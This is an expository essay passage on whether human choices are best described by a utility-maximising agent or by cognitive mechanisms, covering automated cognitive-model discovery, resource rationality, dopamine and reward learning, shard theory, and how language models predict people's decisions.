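Human researchers devised all these theories, and they might have overlooked a shorter description with no utility function. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to search more widely. The language model writes candidate programs, an ordinary fitting procedure measures how well they predict people's choices, and the language model revises the best ones. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to learning from rewards in three species. For each species, the resulting programs predicted behaviour better than human experts' best models.

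Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, searched for programs in four kinds of task. They scored each program by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the program gave to the observed choices. Lower scores are better.

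| Task | Main parts of the best program found | BIC of that program | BIC of best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by four features | Weighted features, one discount parameter | 39.40 | 51.97 |
| Learning from payoffs | Values for actions, separate values for missed payoffs, forgetting | 77.97 | 85.24 |
| Planning two steps ahead | Learned model of the task, search for the best next step | 432.47 | 437.38 |
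| Learning under memory load | Learned values and working memory | 267.25 | 275.20 |

The planning difference was not statistically significant. But the program looks most like an agent in that task, because it learns how likely each first move is to lead to each second stage and then works out the best move.

The program for choosing by features shows how a value calculation can turn into a heuristic. It scores an option as

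V = Σ dᵏvₖfₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where fₖ is a feature, vₖ is how reliably that feature indicates the better option, and d is the discount parameter. If d is 1, every feature counts according to its reliability. If the most reliable feature comes first and d is close to zero, that feature decides almost every choice and the others only break ties, which is a well-known heuristic called Take the Best. Rmus and colleagues report that the program can also imitate giving every feature equal weight. The earlier model needed four parameters to cover the same strategies. Someone might describe a person with a small d as following a rule and a person with d = 1 as weighing up the options, but the two descriptions differ by a single number.

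In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) first searched for programs that predicted behavior accurately. The most accurate programs matched neural networks overall, though not on the human data. They had 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the best handcrafted models, which were all based on theories of reward learning. Halstead effort estimates how hard a program is to understand from its count of variables and operations. The search then simplified the programs as far as it could without letting accuracy fall below a set level. The simplest group had on average only 59% of the effort of the handcrafted models, and nearly all the programs still predicted better than those models.

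In the human task, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys to earn between 1 and 100 points. Suppose Nora presses the same key twice and gets 80 points, then 50. A standard learning rule moves the key's value part of the way towards each payoff, so the earlier 80 still raises that value and makes her more likely to press the key again. In the programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found, the 50 replaces the 80 as the key's value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the average of recent payoffs, which the 80 has raised. The earlier 80 therefore makes her more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data for this pattern and found it. Some programs also included a habit of repeating the same key, which disappeared after one press of a different key.

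These programs contain values and habits but very little planning. One could describe much of Nora's behaviour without mentioning values, by saying that she stays with an option if the last payoff beat the recent average and tends to repeat her choices. A value in such a program is a record of points received and does not explain why she wants points. The programs take points as input because the experimenters decided in advance that points were the reward, so even a perfect program for this task would not identify her goal. An assistant watching Nora on a Friday evening has no rewards recorded in its data.

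The search also favored the agent description. The language models had been trained on the literature on reward learning, and Kasenberg and colleagues note that the programs use its vocabulary, such as "q-values" and "learning rate". Rmus and colleagues gave their language models a simple existing model as a template, although removing it made less difference than removing any other part of the prompt. *OptScientist* (2026), a related search on gambles, constructed expected values from existing theories before looking for formulas. Finding value terms is weaker evidence for an agent description when the search starts with them.

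BIC and Halstead effort only partly measure description length. BIC counts adjustable parameters but not the code around them, and Halstead effort measures how difficult a program is for a human reader. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that different programs may predict exactly the same choices, and suggests adding constraints to the search. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks of the kind that human modellers usually perform. Such constraints may help to choose between two programs, but they come from the researchers rather than from people's behaviour.

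### The best use of limited computation

Resource rationality offers a way to keep the goal and explain the biases too. On this view, people maximise expected utility as well as they can with limited time, memory and computation. Of all the strategies, s, that a person's mind could run, the theory selects the one that maximises

E[u(outcome of s)] − E[cost of computing s].

Ho and Griffiths hoped that this would combine the generality of expected utility theory with more of the accuracy of a list of biases. The description would be shorter because a single principle would replace many separate effects.

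Anchoring makes a good example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box of chocolates is worth $10 to Nora and she has to name a price. She starts from whatever number she has just seen and adjusts towards $10, and each step halves the remaining gap. Every dollar of error costs her 10 cents, and every step costs 20 cents' worth of effort. She doesn't know the gap in advance, but it is usually about $40. Stopping after n steps then costs her, in dollars,

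4 × (½)ⁿ + 0.2n.

This comes to $1.10 for three steps, $1.05 for four and about $1.13 for five, so she should stop after four. One sixteenth of the gap then remains, so after seeing the number 90 she offers $15 instead of $10, which is anchoring. If each step costs 40 cents, three steps are best and she offers $20. The theory therefore predicts the bias, and that it will grow when thinking takes more effort or mistakes matter less.

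The derivation also bears on the earlier puzzle about her offers, which fitted both 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (the number) and 9 + 0.1 × (the number). Someone who adjusts towards the true value has no reason to move if she starts there. In both formulas, 10 is the only number that leads to an offer equal to itself, so the box is worth $10 to her, not $9. But this conclusion depends on the normative assumption that she adjusts towards what the box is worth, and her offers alone still don't favour $10 over $9.

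*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) used the idea to look for good heuristics for gambles. In the problem with the sure $27, someone could save effort by comparing only the most likely payoffs, $27 and $25. That loses money here but could be sensible if unlikely payoffs rarely change which option is better.

In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) tested a similar theory on people's choices. In each game, a person chose ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs. The researchers trained neural networks to earn as much as possible in these games, with a penalty for complicated strategies. Training maximised how well each network predicted future rewards, minus β times a measure of how far its parameters departed from a simple default. This measure is related to the number of bits needed to store the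 strategy. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the reliability of choice. The networks learned only from rewards, not from human choices.

Changing the penalty produced a range of strategies. Heavily penalised networks mostly chose whichever option looked better so far, while the others also considered uncertainty. Binz and Endres compared these networks with 44 people who had each played 20 games. For 42 of the 44, the evidence strongly favoured the networks over a model that considers only the estimated difference in payoffs. The networks also described the group as a whole better than two standard strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB. Thompson sampling in effect draws a random guess for each option from the person's current beliefs and picks the option with the higher guess. UCB gives uncertain options a bonus.

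Their measure of evidence, twice the natural logarithm of the odds, was 72.8 against Thompson sampling and 5,391.4 against UCB. The odds against Thompson sampling are enormous, but 72.8 means that the penalised networks encode the 8,800 choices in only about 53 fewer bits. Thompson sampling fits in one line, so describing the networks probably takes over 53 bits more. If so, Thompson sampling gives the shorter total description, even though it predicts slightly worse. The theory penalises the bits a person needs to store a strategy, and a strategy that needs few bits can still take a long explanation to derive. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because each person could be matched with a different network, while everyone was matched with the same version of Thompson sampling.

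Critics could object that resource rationality can explain anything. If a researcher may choose the costs, the available strategies and the environment after seeing the behaviour, some choice will make the behaviour optimal. Ostwald and colleagues state that any policy is optimal under some sufficiently unconstrained cost function, and that this alone need not explain the policy. In the extreme case, the researcher could assign an infinite cost to thinking of any action other than the one Nora takes. This is the same move as in the greedy pair, except that her behaviour is copied into the costs instead of the reward function.

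Researchers can restrict this freedom by fixing the costs before looking at the behaviour, or by estimating them in one task and using them to predict another. They can also change the costs, for example by adding time pressure, and see whether anchoring grows as predicted. Binz and Endres averaged over all the penalty strengths instead of crediting each person with the best one. Averaging spreads a theory's probability across its possible settings, as Orseau and colleagues' mixtures do. With such restrictions, resource rationality makes predictions that can fail. For example, none of the 44 people best matched one of the intermediate penalty strengths, which Binz and Endres could not explain.

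This reply works best where experimenters control both the rewards and the effort required, which they don't in everyday life. Suppose that refusing a third drink takes Nora some effort because she has to think of an excuse while her friends are watching. If that effort is computational, she may be drinking more than she wants because her attention is limited, and an assistant could help by suggesting an excuse in advance. If it is the discomfort of disappointing her friends, it may belong in her utility function, and the third drink may be worth it to her. Both explanations subtract the same amount from the value of refusing, so they predict the same choice.

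## Does the brain learn from reward, and would that settle the question?

If choices alone can't show whether Nora's third drink is a mistake, evidence from her brain might. A signal that trains her behaviour would be an obvious candidate for her reward function, and nobody would have to infer one from her choices. Many neuroscientists think dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release, carries such a signal.

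### Dopamine and prediction errors

Suppose a light comes on, a monkey touches a lever, and juice follows. The temporal difference (TD) algorithm, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, keeps an estimate, V, of how much future reward to expect in each situation. After each step, it revises the estimate:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V).

Here r is the reward received during the step, V′ is the estimate for the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

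Suppose the light has a value of 0.2 and the lever 0.8, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Moving from the light to the lever brings no juice, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the light's value rises to 0.252. The light gains value from the lever's value, which is how the algorithm links events that are far apart in time. If no juice then comes and nothing else follows, the error is −0.8 and the lever's value falls to 0.72.

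*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this algorithm with recordings from single neurons in monkeys doing such a task. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came at the light instead. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. These responses, found in 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons, matched the prediction error rather than the reward itself.

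A match of this kind doesn't show that dopamine causes learning. Later researchers tested whether it does by using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound is then added, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because it already expects the food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which artificially stimulating a rat's dopamine neurons was enough to overcome blocking. In other experiments, suppressing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing result.

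Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm that will either greatly improve the TD account or abandon it. The activity of many dopamine neurons doesn't resemble a prediction error. Some respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, which a signal about value alone should not do. In the experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated learned which event followed which, even when the later event was worthless to them. The stimulation did not make the preceding cues valuable.

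Another challenge for TD models is that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone predicts sugar water. Mice with 60 seconds between trials took 94 trials on average to start licking in anticipation, while mice with 600 seconds between trials took 8.8, so both groups needed about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. A TD model can reproduce these results if someone sets its learning rate, α, ten times higher for the slower schedule, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which each reward prompts the animal to learn which cues tend to come before it.

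Supporters of forward prediction have evidence too. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened what animals had learned about a cue more when the rewards came without warning than when a second cue preceded them, and argued that only forward prediction explains this. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, so that rewards after the second cue protected what they had learned about the first. Both sides accept that the brain learns from rewards, but they disagree about how.

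### Stored values and plans

The V in the equation is a cached value. It summarises how much reward followed in the past, without recording what the reward was. An animal or person can instead plan with a model of the world, working out what each action would lead to and how good that would be.

Suppose Nora's usual bar replaces the band with karaoke, which she hates. If she relies on a cached value that starts at 1, and each karaoke evening brings no reward, then with α = 0.1 it takes seven bad evenings for the value to fall below one half. If she plans, she can stay at home as soon as someone tells her about the change. The two cases differ in the planner but not in the reward function, because her likes and dislikes are the same in both.

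The dopamine signal seems to draw on both kinds of value. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, making a particular reward less desirable immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, which would not happen if the signal relied only on cached values, because those change only with new experience. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. Their dopamine release fitted prediction errors best when the predictions came from beliefs about which option was currently good.

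It is hard to measure how much people plan. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), a fitted model suggested that participants planned a great deal, but the raw data did not show the simplest sign of planning, which is repeating a choice after it has been rewarded from a different starting point. The paper suggests that participants had too many options to remember and forgot some of what they had learned. A researcher who ignored memory would therefore have misjudged how much they planned.

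### Working memory and habit

Memory may account for much more than this. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people. Participants saw pictures, such as a cat or a cow, and had to learn which of three keys went with each one. Each block contained two to six pictures, and in six of the datasets the feedback after each key press was always truthful. People could remember the right answers for two pictures but could not keep all six in mind, so in larger blocks they had to rely more on a slower process. Researchers, including Collins, had assumed in earlier models that this slower process was reinforcement learning.

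Collins tested the assumption by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from reward should increasingly avoid a wrong key they have already tried. People did this in blocks with few pictures, but the avoidance disappeared in six-picture blocks in four of the five datasets that had them. In two datasets, when people made a mistake late in the larger blocks, they mostly pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

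The model that fitted best combines working memory with a habit. Working memory learns an answer at once, but it holds only a few answers and soon loses them. The habit strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person presses, right or wrong. Its learning rule drops γV′ and always sets r to 1. Suppose a link has a strength of 0.2 and α is 0.1. After a wrong answer, reward learning lowers the strength to 0.18, but the habit raises it to 0.28, or somewhat less if the person learns less from errors.

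A habit like this can't find the right key by itself, and in simulations of a simple choice task it did no better than chance. But when working memory picks the right option often enough, the habit repeats it, and the habit's own choices in such a task come to look much like those of a reinforcement learner. The habit model also doesn't take longer to describe than the reward-learning model, since changing one constant from 0 to 1 in the reward-learning model produces it.

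The result held in the remaining dataset, in which 34 people got misleading feedback on some trials. But Collins does not rule out reinforcement learning. A model with all three processes fitted worse but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and reward might play a larger role in other tasks. If Nora's drinking works like people's responses to the pictures, she might have matched her friends' rounds on a few evenings for some good reason, and then continued because she had done it before, even after evenings she regretted.

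Experiments on mice suggest how the brain might do this. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes dopamine activity in one part of the striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons. This activity reinforces repeated links between sounds and movements, regardless of their value. By itself it can't support learning from reward, but it helps fix associations that reward learning has already found. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) had proposed a similar arrangement in theory, in which a habit system learns by copying a goal-directed one. So even when dopamine trains an action, it need not be because the action was rewarding.

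A much larger dataset also counts against the standard learning rule. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 862 people in the four-key task that Kasenberg and colleagues studied, where payoffs drifted.

| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best reinforcement-learning model | 60.6% |
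| Same structure, update rule learned by a network | 60.8% |
| Adds information about the options not chosen | 65.4% |
| Adds a detailed memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 68.3% |

The memory model still learns from reward, but it computes no prediction errors. It turns the latest payoff directly into a value, in a way that depends on earlier payoffs. The programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found also suggest learning from reward without prediction errors. The researchers first read the programs' update as the usual gradual, error-driven rule, but after automatically removing parts of the code, they saw that each new payoff could simply replace the old value.

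The percentages come from the probabilities the models gave to people's choices, so they can be converted roughly into bits. The best reinforcement-learning model needs about 0.72 bits to encode each choice, and the memory model about 0.55. Over the 617,871 choices in the dataset, the memory model would save around 107,000 bits, enough to encode about 6,700 network parameters at 16 bits each. For one person making a few hundred choices, it would save well under 200 bits, and the reinforcement-learning model, with its six parameters, would almost certainly give the shorter description.

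### Training on reward without wanting it

Even if the TD account were right in every detail, it would be a mistake to read Nora's goals directly from the signal that trains her. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, explains why in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent who makes plans to satisfy her desires, and a demon inside her head who edits those desires. The demon compares how much she desired something with the reward that followed, and adjusts the desire to reduce the difference. It doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules. For example, when an unexpected reward arrives, it makes whatever she was thinking about more appealing.

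Together, the agent and the demon form a system that maximises reward. But the agent does the planning, and she plans for whatever she has come to desire, which is generally not the reward signal. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Because candy already predicts it, there is no error left, so the demon makes no edit and she goes on wanting candy. The same blocking effect kept the rat from learning about the sound. Byrnes thinks most people have some desire to feel good for its own sake, but that it competes with many other desires.

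Heroin illustrates the difference between reward and desire. In an online discussion, one researcher proposed that human preferences are mostly the output of the brain's critic, the part of a reinforcement-learning system that estimates future reward. Another participant objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but it would be wrong to say that they preferred heroin. They said their aversion came from everything they had learned in life, so anyone who examined only their reward circuitry would miss it. The researcher replied that the critic is still involved, because it assigns a very low value to withdrawal and stealing to pay for another dose when people imagine them. The two largely agreed in the end, since a learned estimate can be far from the reward that someone would actually get.

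What a person endorses on reflection can differ from both, as it does for someone who is addicted and wants to stop.

| | Heroin, for someone who has never tried it | Heroin, for someone addicted who wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal if they take it | High | High |
| Learned estimate of its value | Low | High |
| Judgement on reflection | Against | Against |

An assistant that maximised the reward signal would give heroin to both people. If it followed the learned estimates, it would give it only to the one who is trying to stop. To help that person quit, it would have to follow their considered judgement, which none of the experiments above measured. Preferring that judgement is a normative assumption. Anyone who hoped to read values from the structure of the brain would have to make this assumption, or an alternative, before knowing what to look for.

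Learned desires may not form a utility function either. Byrnes notes that nothing forces the demon's edits to be consistent, so a plan can be attractive when someone thinks about it one way and unattractive when they think about it another way. For example, someone can want to get an early start and also want to stay in bed. His definition of desire covers anything that makes a person do one thing rather than another, including a craving for a cigarette, and he says it is almost true by definition that people choose the more desirable plan. On this definition, Nora desired her third drink, whether or not she was right to have it.

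### Shards and concepts

In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, this kind of inconsistency is central to what values are. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, in the circumstances where they occurred. Over a lifetime, this produces many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in some contexts. Nora might have one shard for seeking her friends' company, which is strong in the bar, and another for protecting her health, which is strong when she reads a letter from her doctor. Her actions depend on which shards are active and how strongly. On this view, it would be wrong to call one her real goal and the other a bias.

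This falls between the two kinds of description. Each shard pushes towards some outcome, as a goal does, but the situation triggers it, as in a mechanism description. Whether the description is short depends on how many shards a person has, which the theory doesn't specify. Someone could explain almost any action by adding another shard, and the description would then be no shorter than a list of cognitive effects. Collins's results also raise the possibility that some of these influences grew from repetition, with little help from reward.

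Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives reward a smaller role. He thinks human values are mostly concepts that people learn from their culture, largely through language. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will see and hear, and much of what people hear is talk about what is fair, decent or shameful. Prediction alone is enough to form these concepts. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to them, and the feelings spread to related ideas. Basic rewards such as food and warmth dominate when someone is hungry or cold, but they give little guidance once those needs are met. People are then more likely to ask what they should do, and to answer with concepts they have absorbed from others.

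If Millidge is right, a complete record of Nora's rewards would not reveal what she values. She may stay for a third round because she thinks of herself as a loyal friend, and the record would not show what she means by loyalty. The record would not be an independent standard either, because Millidge thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can feed its own judgements back into the reward signal. Byrnes describes a similar process in someone low on salt who thinks of eating a salty cracker. The person's brain has learned to predict that eating it will bring salt, and older parts of the brain make the thought rewarding because the body needs salt, so the reward depends partly on the person's own model of the world.

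Millidge calls his account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. It does explain why a conversation can change what someone values, which would be strange if values were a fixed function in the brain. It explains less clearly why people who grew up with the same concepts care about such different things, or why Nora acts on loyalty at eleven in the evening and on health the next morning. Millidge answers that habits and basic rewards often conflict with the concepts people profess, but that makes it harder to say which of these are Nora's values.

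### A short rule and a long life

Neuroscience supports the broad biological claim that the brain learns from reward more than it supports the other claims that can lie behind calling a person a reinforcement-learning agent. Good results make actions more likely, and in animals the dopamine system helps cause this. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that much of the disagreement over whether the brain does reinforcement learning is about how broadly to define the term. He thinks the brain doesn't qualify if the term means one of the algorithms that AI researchers currently use. The evidence for temporal-difference (TD) errors is strongest in simple animal tasks, and models with richer memory or habit now account better for human choices. None of these results shows that adults act to maximise a reward.

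A simple learning rule could still be the basis of a short description. Byrnes notes that the reward function is a tiny part of a reinforcement-learning system's code but has an enormous influence on what the system does. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, can learn a board game from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were swapped, it would become very good at losing. The trained network has a huge number of parameters, but one could describe it exactly by giving the rules of the game, the reward, the training code and the random numbers used. The description needs no other data because AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, but reproducing the network from it would take as much computation as the original training.

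Nora's behaviour came from what happened to her. Apart from a small constant, c, the length of the shortest program for her policy satisfies

K(π) ≤ K(learning rule and reward) + K(experience) + c.

The learning rule may be short and roughly the same for everyone, but her experience is her own and could take a great many bits to record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule takes 500 bits and each Friday evening over ten years takes 20, for a total of 10,900 bits for 520 evenings. Her habit of taking another glass when a friend does could be stated directly in perhaps 200 bits. Using the rule and the record gives a shorter description only if they also account for at least 54 other habits of that length. They might, since those evenings also shaped how she talks, whom she trusts and what she finds funny. But many different histories would have left her with the same habits, and a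 description of her behaviour doesn't need to specify which one she had.

Nora's culture could shorten the description of her more than her reward history does. Millidge thinks that human values can't be specified exactly but can be compressed a great deal, because they consist of concepts that so many people share. Defining "a loyal friend" from scratch would take a very long program, but if the description language already contains the concept, it takes only a few bits to say that Nora wants to be one.

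## Which description do trained models of people arrive at?

Language models learn from text that people have written about each other, so they start with concepts like loyalty. Some now predict human choices better than psychologists' theories do. This makes them a natural place to look for an answer, but asking which description they arrive at can mean three different things.

The description a trained model arrives at can mean the hypothesis a simplicity prior would favour given the data, which researchers can estimate by searching for short programs that predict behaviour well. It can also mean the structure that training has built inside a network. For example, one part of the network might store what Nora wants while another works out how she would get it. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity to find out. Or it can mean the account a model gives when someone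 asks it to predict or explain a choice. These can differ, since a network might predict Nora's drinking from thousands of separate habits and still write that she drinks to please her friends, because people usually explain drinking that way.

### The simplest programs for a game

The best evidence about which hypothesis a simplicity prior would favour comes from repeated rock-paper-scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 129,087 choices by 411 people playing against computer opponents, all of which followed exploitable patterns. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to run the same kind of program search as Castro and colleagues. The search started from a program that plays each move a third of the time, as game theory recommends. It rewarded accurate predictions and penalised Halstead effort, which estimates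 how hard a program is to understand. The researchers then picked the simplest program whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best.

For people, this program stores a value for each move given what both players did in the previous round. It also counts how often the opponent has played each move, uses the counts to forecast the opponent's next move, and tends to repeat its own last move. The values and the forecast belong to an agent description, while the repetition is a cognitive effect. Nearly all the accurate programs in the search learned values in some form.

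This supports an agent description, with two reservations that also apply to Kasenberg and colleagues' search. The programs received the points as input, and they were generated by a language model that had already been exposed to the existing theories. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about behaviour and don't claim that people's minds work as the programs do.

The rule for picking a program also differs from choosing the shortest total description. Accuracy is the typical probability that a program assigns to each choice. If that is about 0.40, losing 0.005 lengthens the description of the choices by about 0.018 bits per choice, or 2,300 bits over the whole dataset. A program that is less accurate by this much shortens the total description only if its code is at least 2,300 bits shorter, or about 290 characters.

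*Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also used a simplicity prior, searching for programs that earn high rewards in repeated choice tasks and giving shorter programs more weight. Some of the resulting strategies are hard to get from the usual gradual updating of values, such as learning differently from rewarded and unrewarded trials or switching abruptly between a few internal states. A rule such as "stay until two losses in a row, then switch" can earn a good deal of reward without storing any values. The goal of earning rewards is then only in the test that selected the program, much as pleasant evenings could have trained Nora's habit of matching her friends.

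### What models write about other people's choices

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five language models what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems from choices13k, the large dataset of gambles. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table gives the correlation of their predictions with the choices of someone who always picks the higher expected value, and with people's actual choices.

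| Model | How it answered | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Directly | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | After reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | Directly | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | After reasoning | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | After reasoning | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Directly | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | After reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
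| GPT-4o | Directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | After reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlate with expected value at only 0.48. Reasoning moved the models' predictions much closer to expected value but only a little closer to people's choices. It also made the models give the same answer every time, so their predictions were all-or-nothing. If 70% of people take a gamble, a model that always predicts "takes it" is off by 30 percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo's squared error therefore rose from 0.137 to 0.160 with reasoning, even though its correlation with people's choices improved. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people do.

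The direct answers did not follow a psychologist's list of biases either. When Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers, the best account was that the model sometimes used the stated probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

A second experiment asked language models to infer preferences from someone's choices among bags of sweets. The task was to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggests that the person likes one particular sweet. Taking that sweet alone when the other bag held two sweets is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. In an earlier psychology study, people's rankings on this task correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes noisy rationality. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings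 departed further from the rational model's, and GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational model's (0.74 at most).

So people choose less rationally than they expect others to, and the models match what people expect better than what they choose. That could be useful, because Armstrong and Mindermann defined the sensible planner-reward pair as the one that agrees with human judgement. But the task with the sweets has no obvious biases to discount, so agreement on it doesn't show that a model and a person would agree about whether Nora's third drink is a mistake.

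### Does the lean towards rationality persist?

Newer models that developers have trained to reason still lean this way in their own choices between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected value at between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was probably so low because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart most from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people, and the highest correlation between any leading model and people was 0.42.

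Ge and colleagues compared training methods by testing different versions of the same open models. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained in mathematics behaved like a reasoning model, and other pairs showed the same pattern. But a model's own gambles are only indirect evidence of how it predicts people, since it could gamble carefully itself and still predict that people won't.

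In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict people's responses in experiments. They assembled transcripts from 208,021 participants and calculated the probability that each model gave to the participants' actual responses. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, almost always did better than the version its developers had trained further to follow instructions or to reason. In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and instruction-following ones grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

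This suggests that later training, rather than the text itself, pushes models towards an overly rational picture of people. Binz and colleagues similarly suggest that, on reasoning tasks, a base model may have picked up human biases that training for correct answers then overwrites. However, they measured how well the predictions fit, not whether the errors lean towards expected value.

The lean also differs between beliefs and preferences. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave an older generation of models questions psychologists had used to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered the belief questions more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. On the preference questions, they answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 gave it to one. Described as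 agents, these models combine a better planner than people have with something closer to a human utility function.

Results from strategic games are similarly mixed. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models won more often than people did. The simplest accurate programs for these models kept more detailed records of the opponent than those for people, such as how often the opponent played each move after each of its own previous moves. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed earlier comparisons, mostly with older models. Teo proposes that people's play is the textbook solution plus a correction for limited computation, while language models retrieve the textbook solution from their training text. This fits guessing games, in which models play closer to the textbook solution than people do, but it fits cooperation badly. In a one-shot prisoner's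 dilemma, the textbook solution is never to cooperate, because betraying the other player always earns more. People cooperated 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 65% of the time.

### Training a model to explain choices

A language model asked about gambles usually gives whatever explanation its earlier training has made likely. Zhu and colleagues instead trained one to give explanations that lead to good predictions. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, and problems from choices13k. For each problem, the model wrote twelve answers, each with some reasoning followed by a prediction of how many people would take each option. The main reward for an answer was

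1 − |predicted share − actual share|,

and reinforcement learning made reasoning that earned more reward more likely.

On 1,462 problems held out from training, the mean squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148, so the typical error fell from about 26 percentage points to 12. Plain fine-tuning, which trained the same model to output the shares without reasoning, reached 0.0144. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

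Zhu and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the psychological ideas in the reasoning. Expected value and risk aversion each made up about 29% to 36% of the thoughts. In the final count, expected value had 6,495 mentions, risk aversion 5,210, loss aversion 1,676, and the certainty effect, which is the extra pull of a sure thing, 1,453. Zhu and colleagues took this as a reason to pay more attention to rational theories of choice. The account looks like an agent description with a few corrections. However, the instructions to GPT-4.1 gave expected value, loss aversion and risk aversion as sample labels, and these became the three most common labels, so the samples may have inflated the counts.

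The reasoning affects the predictions. When the untrained model received the trained model's reasoning and only had to finish the answer, its error dropped to 0.0212. When the trained model received the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695. But a model can also predict well without such reasoning. The fine-tuned models were just as accurate, yet the reasoning Zhu and colleagues made them write did not help the untrained model. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, rarely calculated expected values in its reasoning and predicted poorly after reinforcement learning, with an error of 0.0526. With plain fine-tuning, the same model's error was 0.0162.

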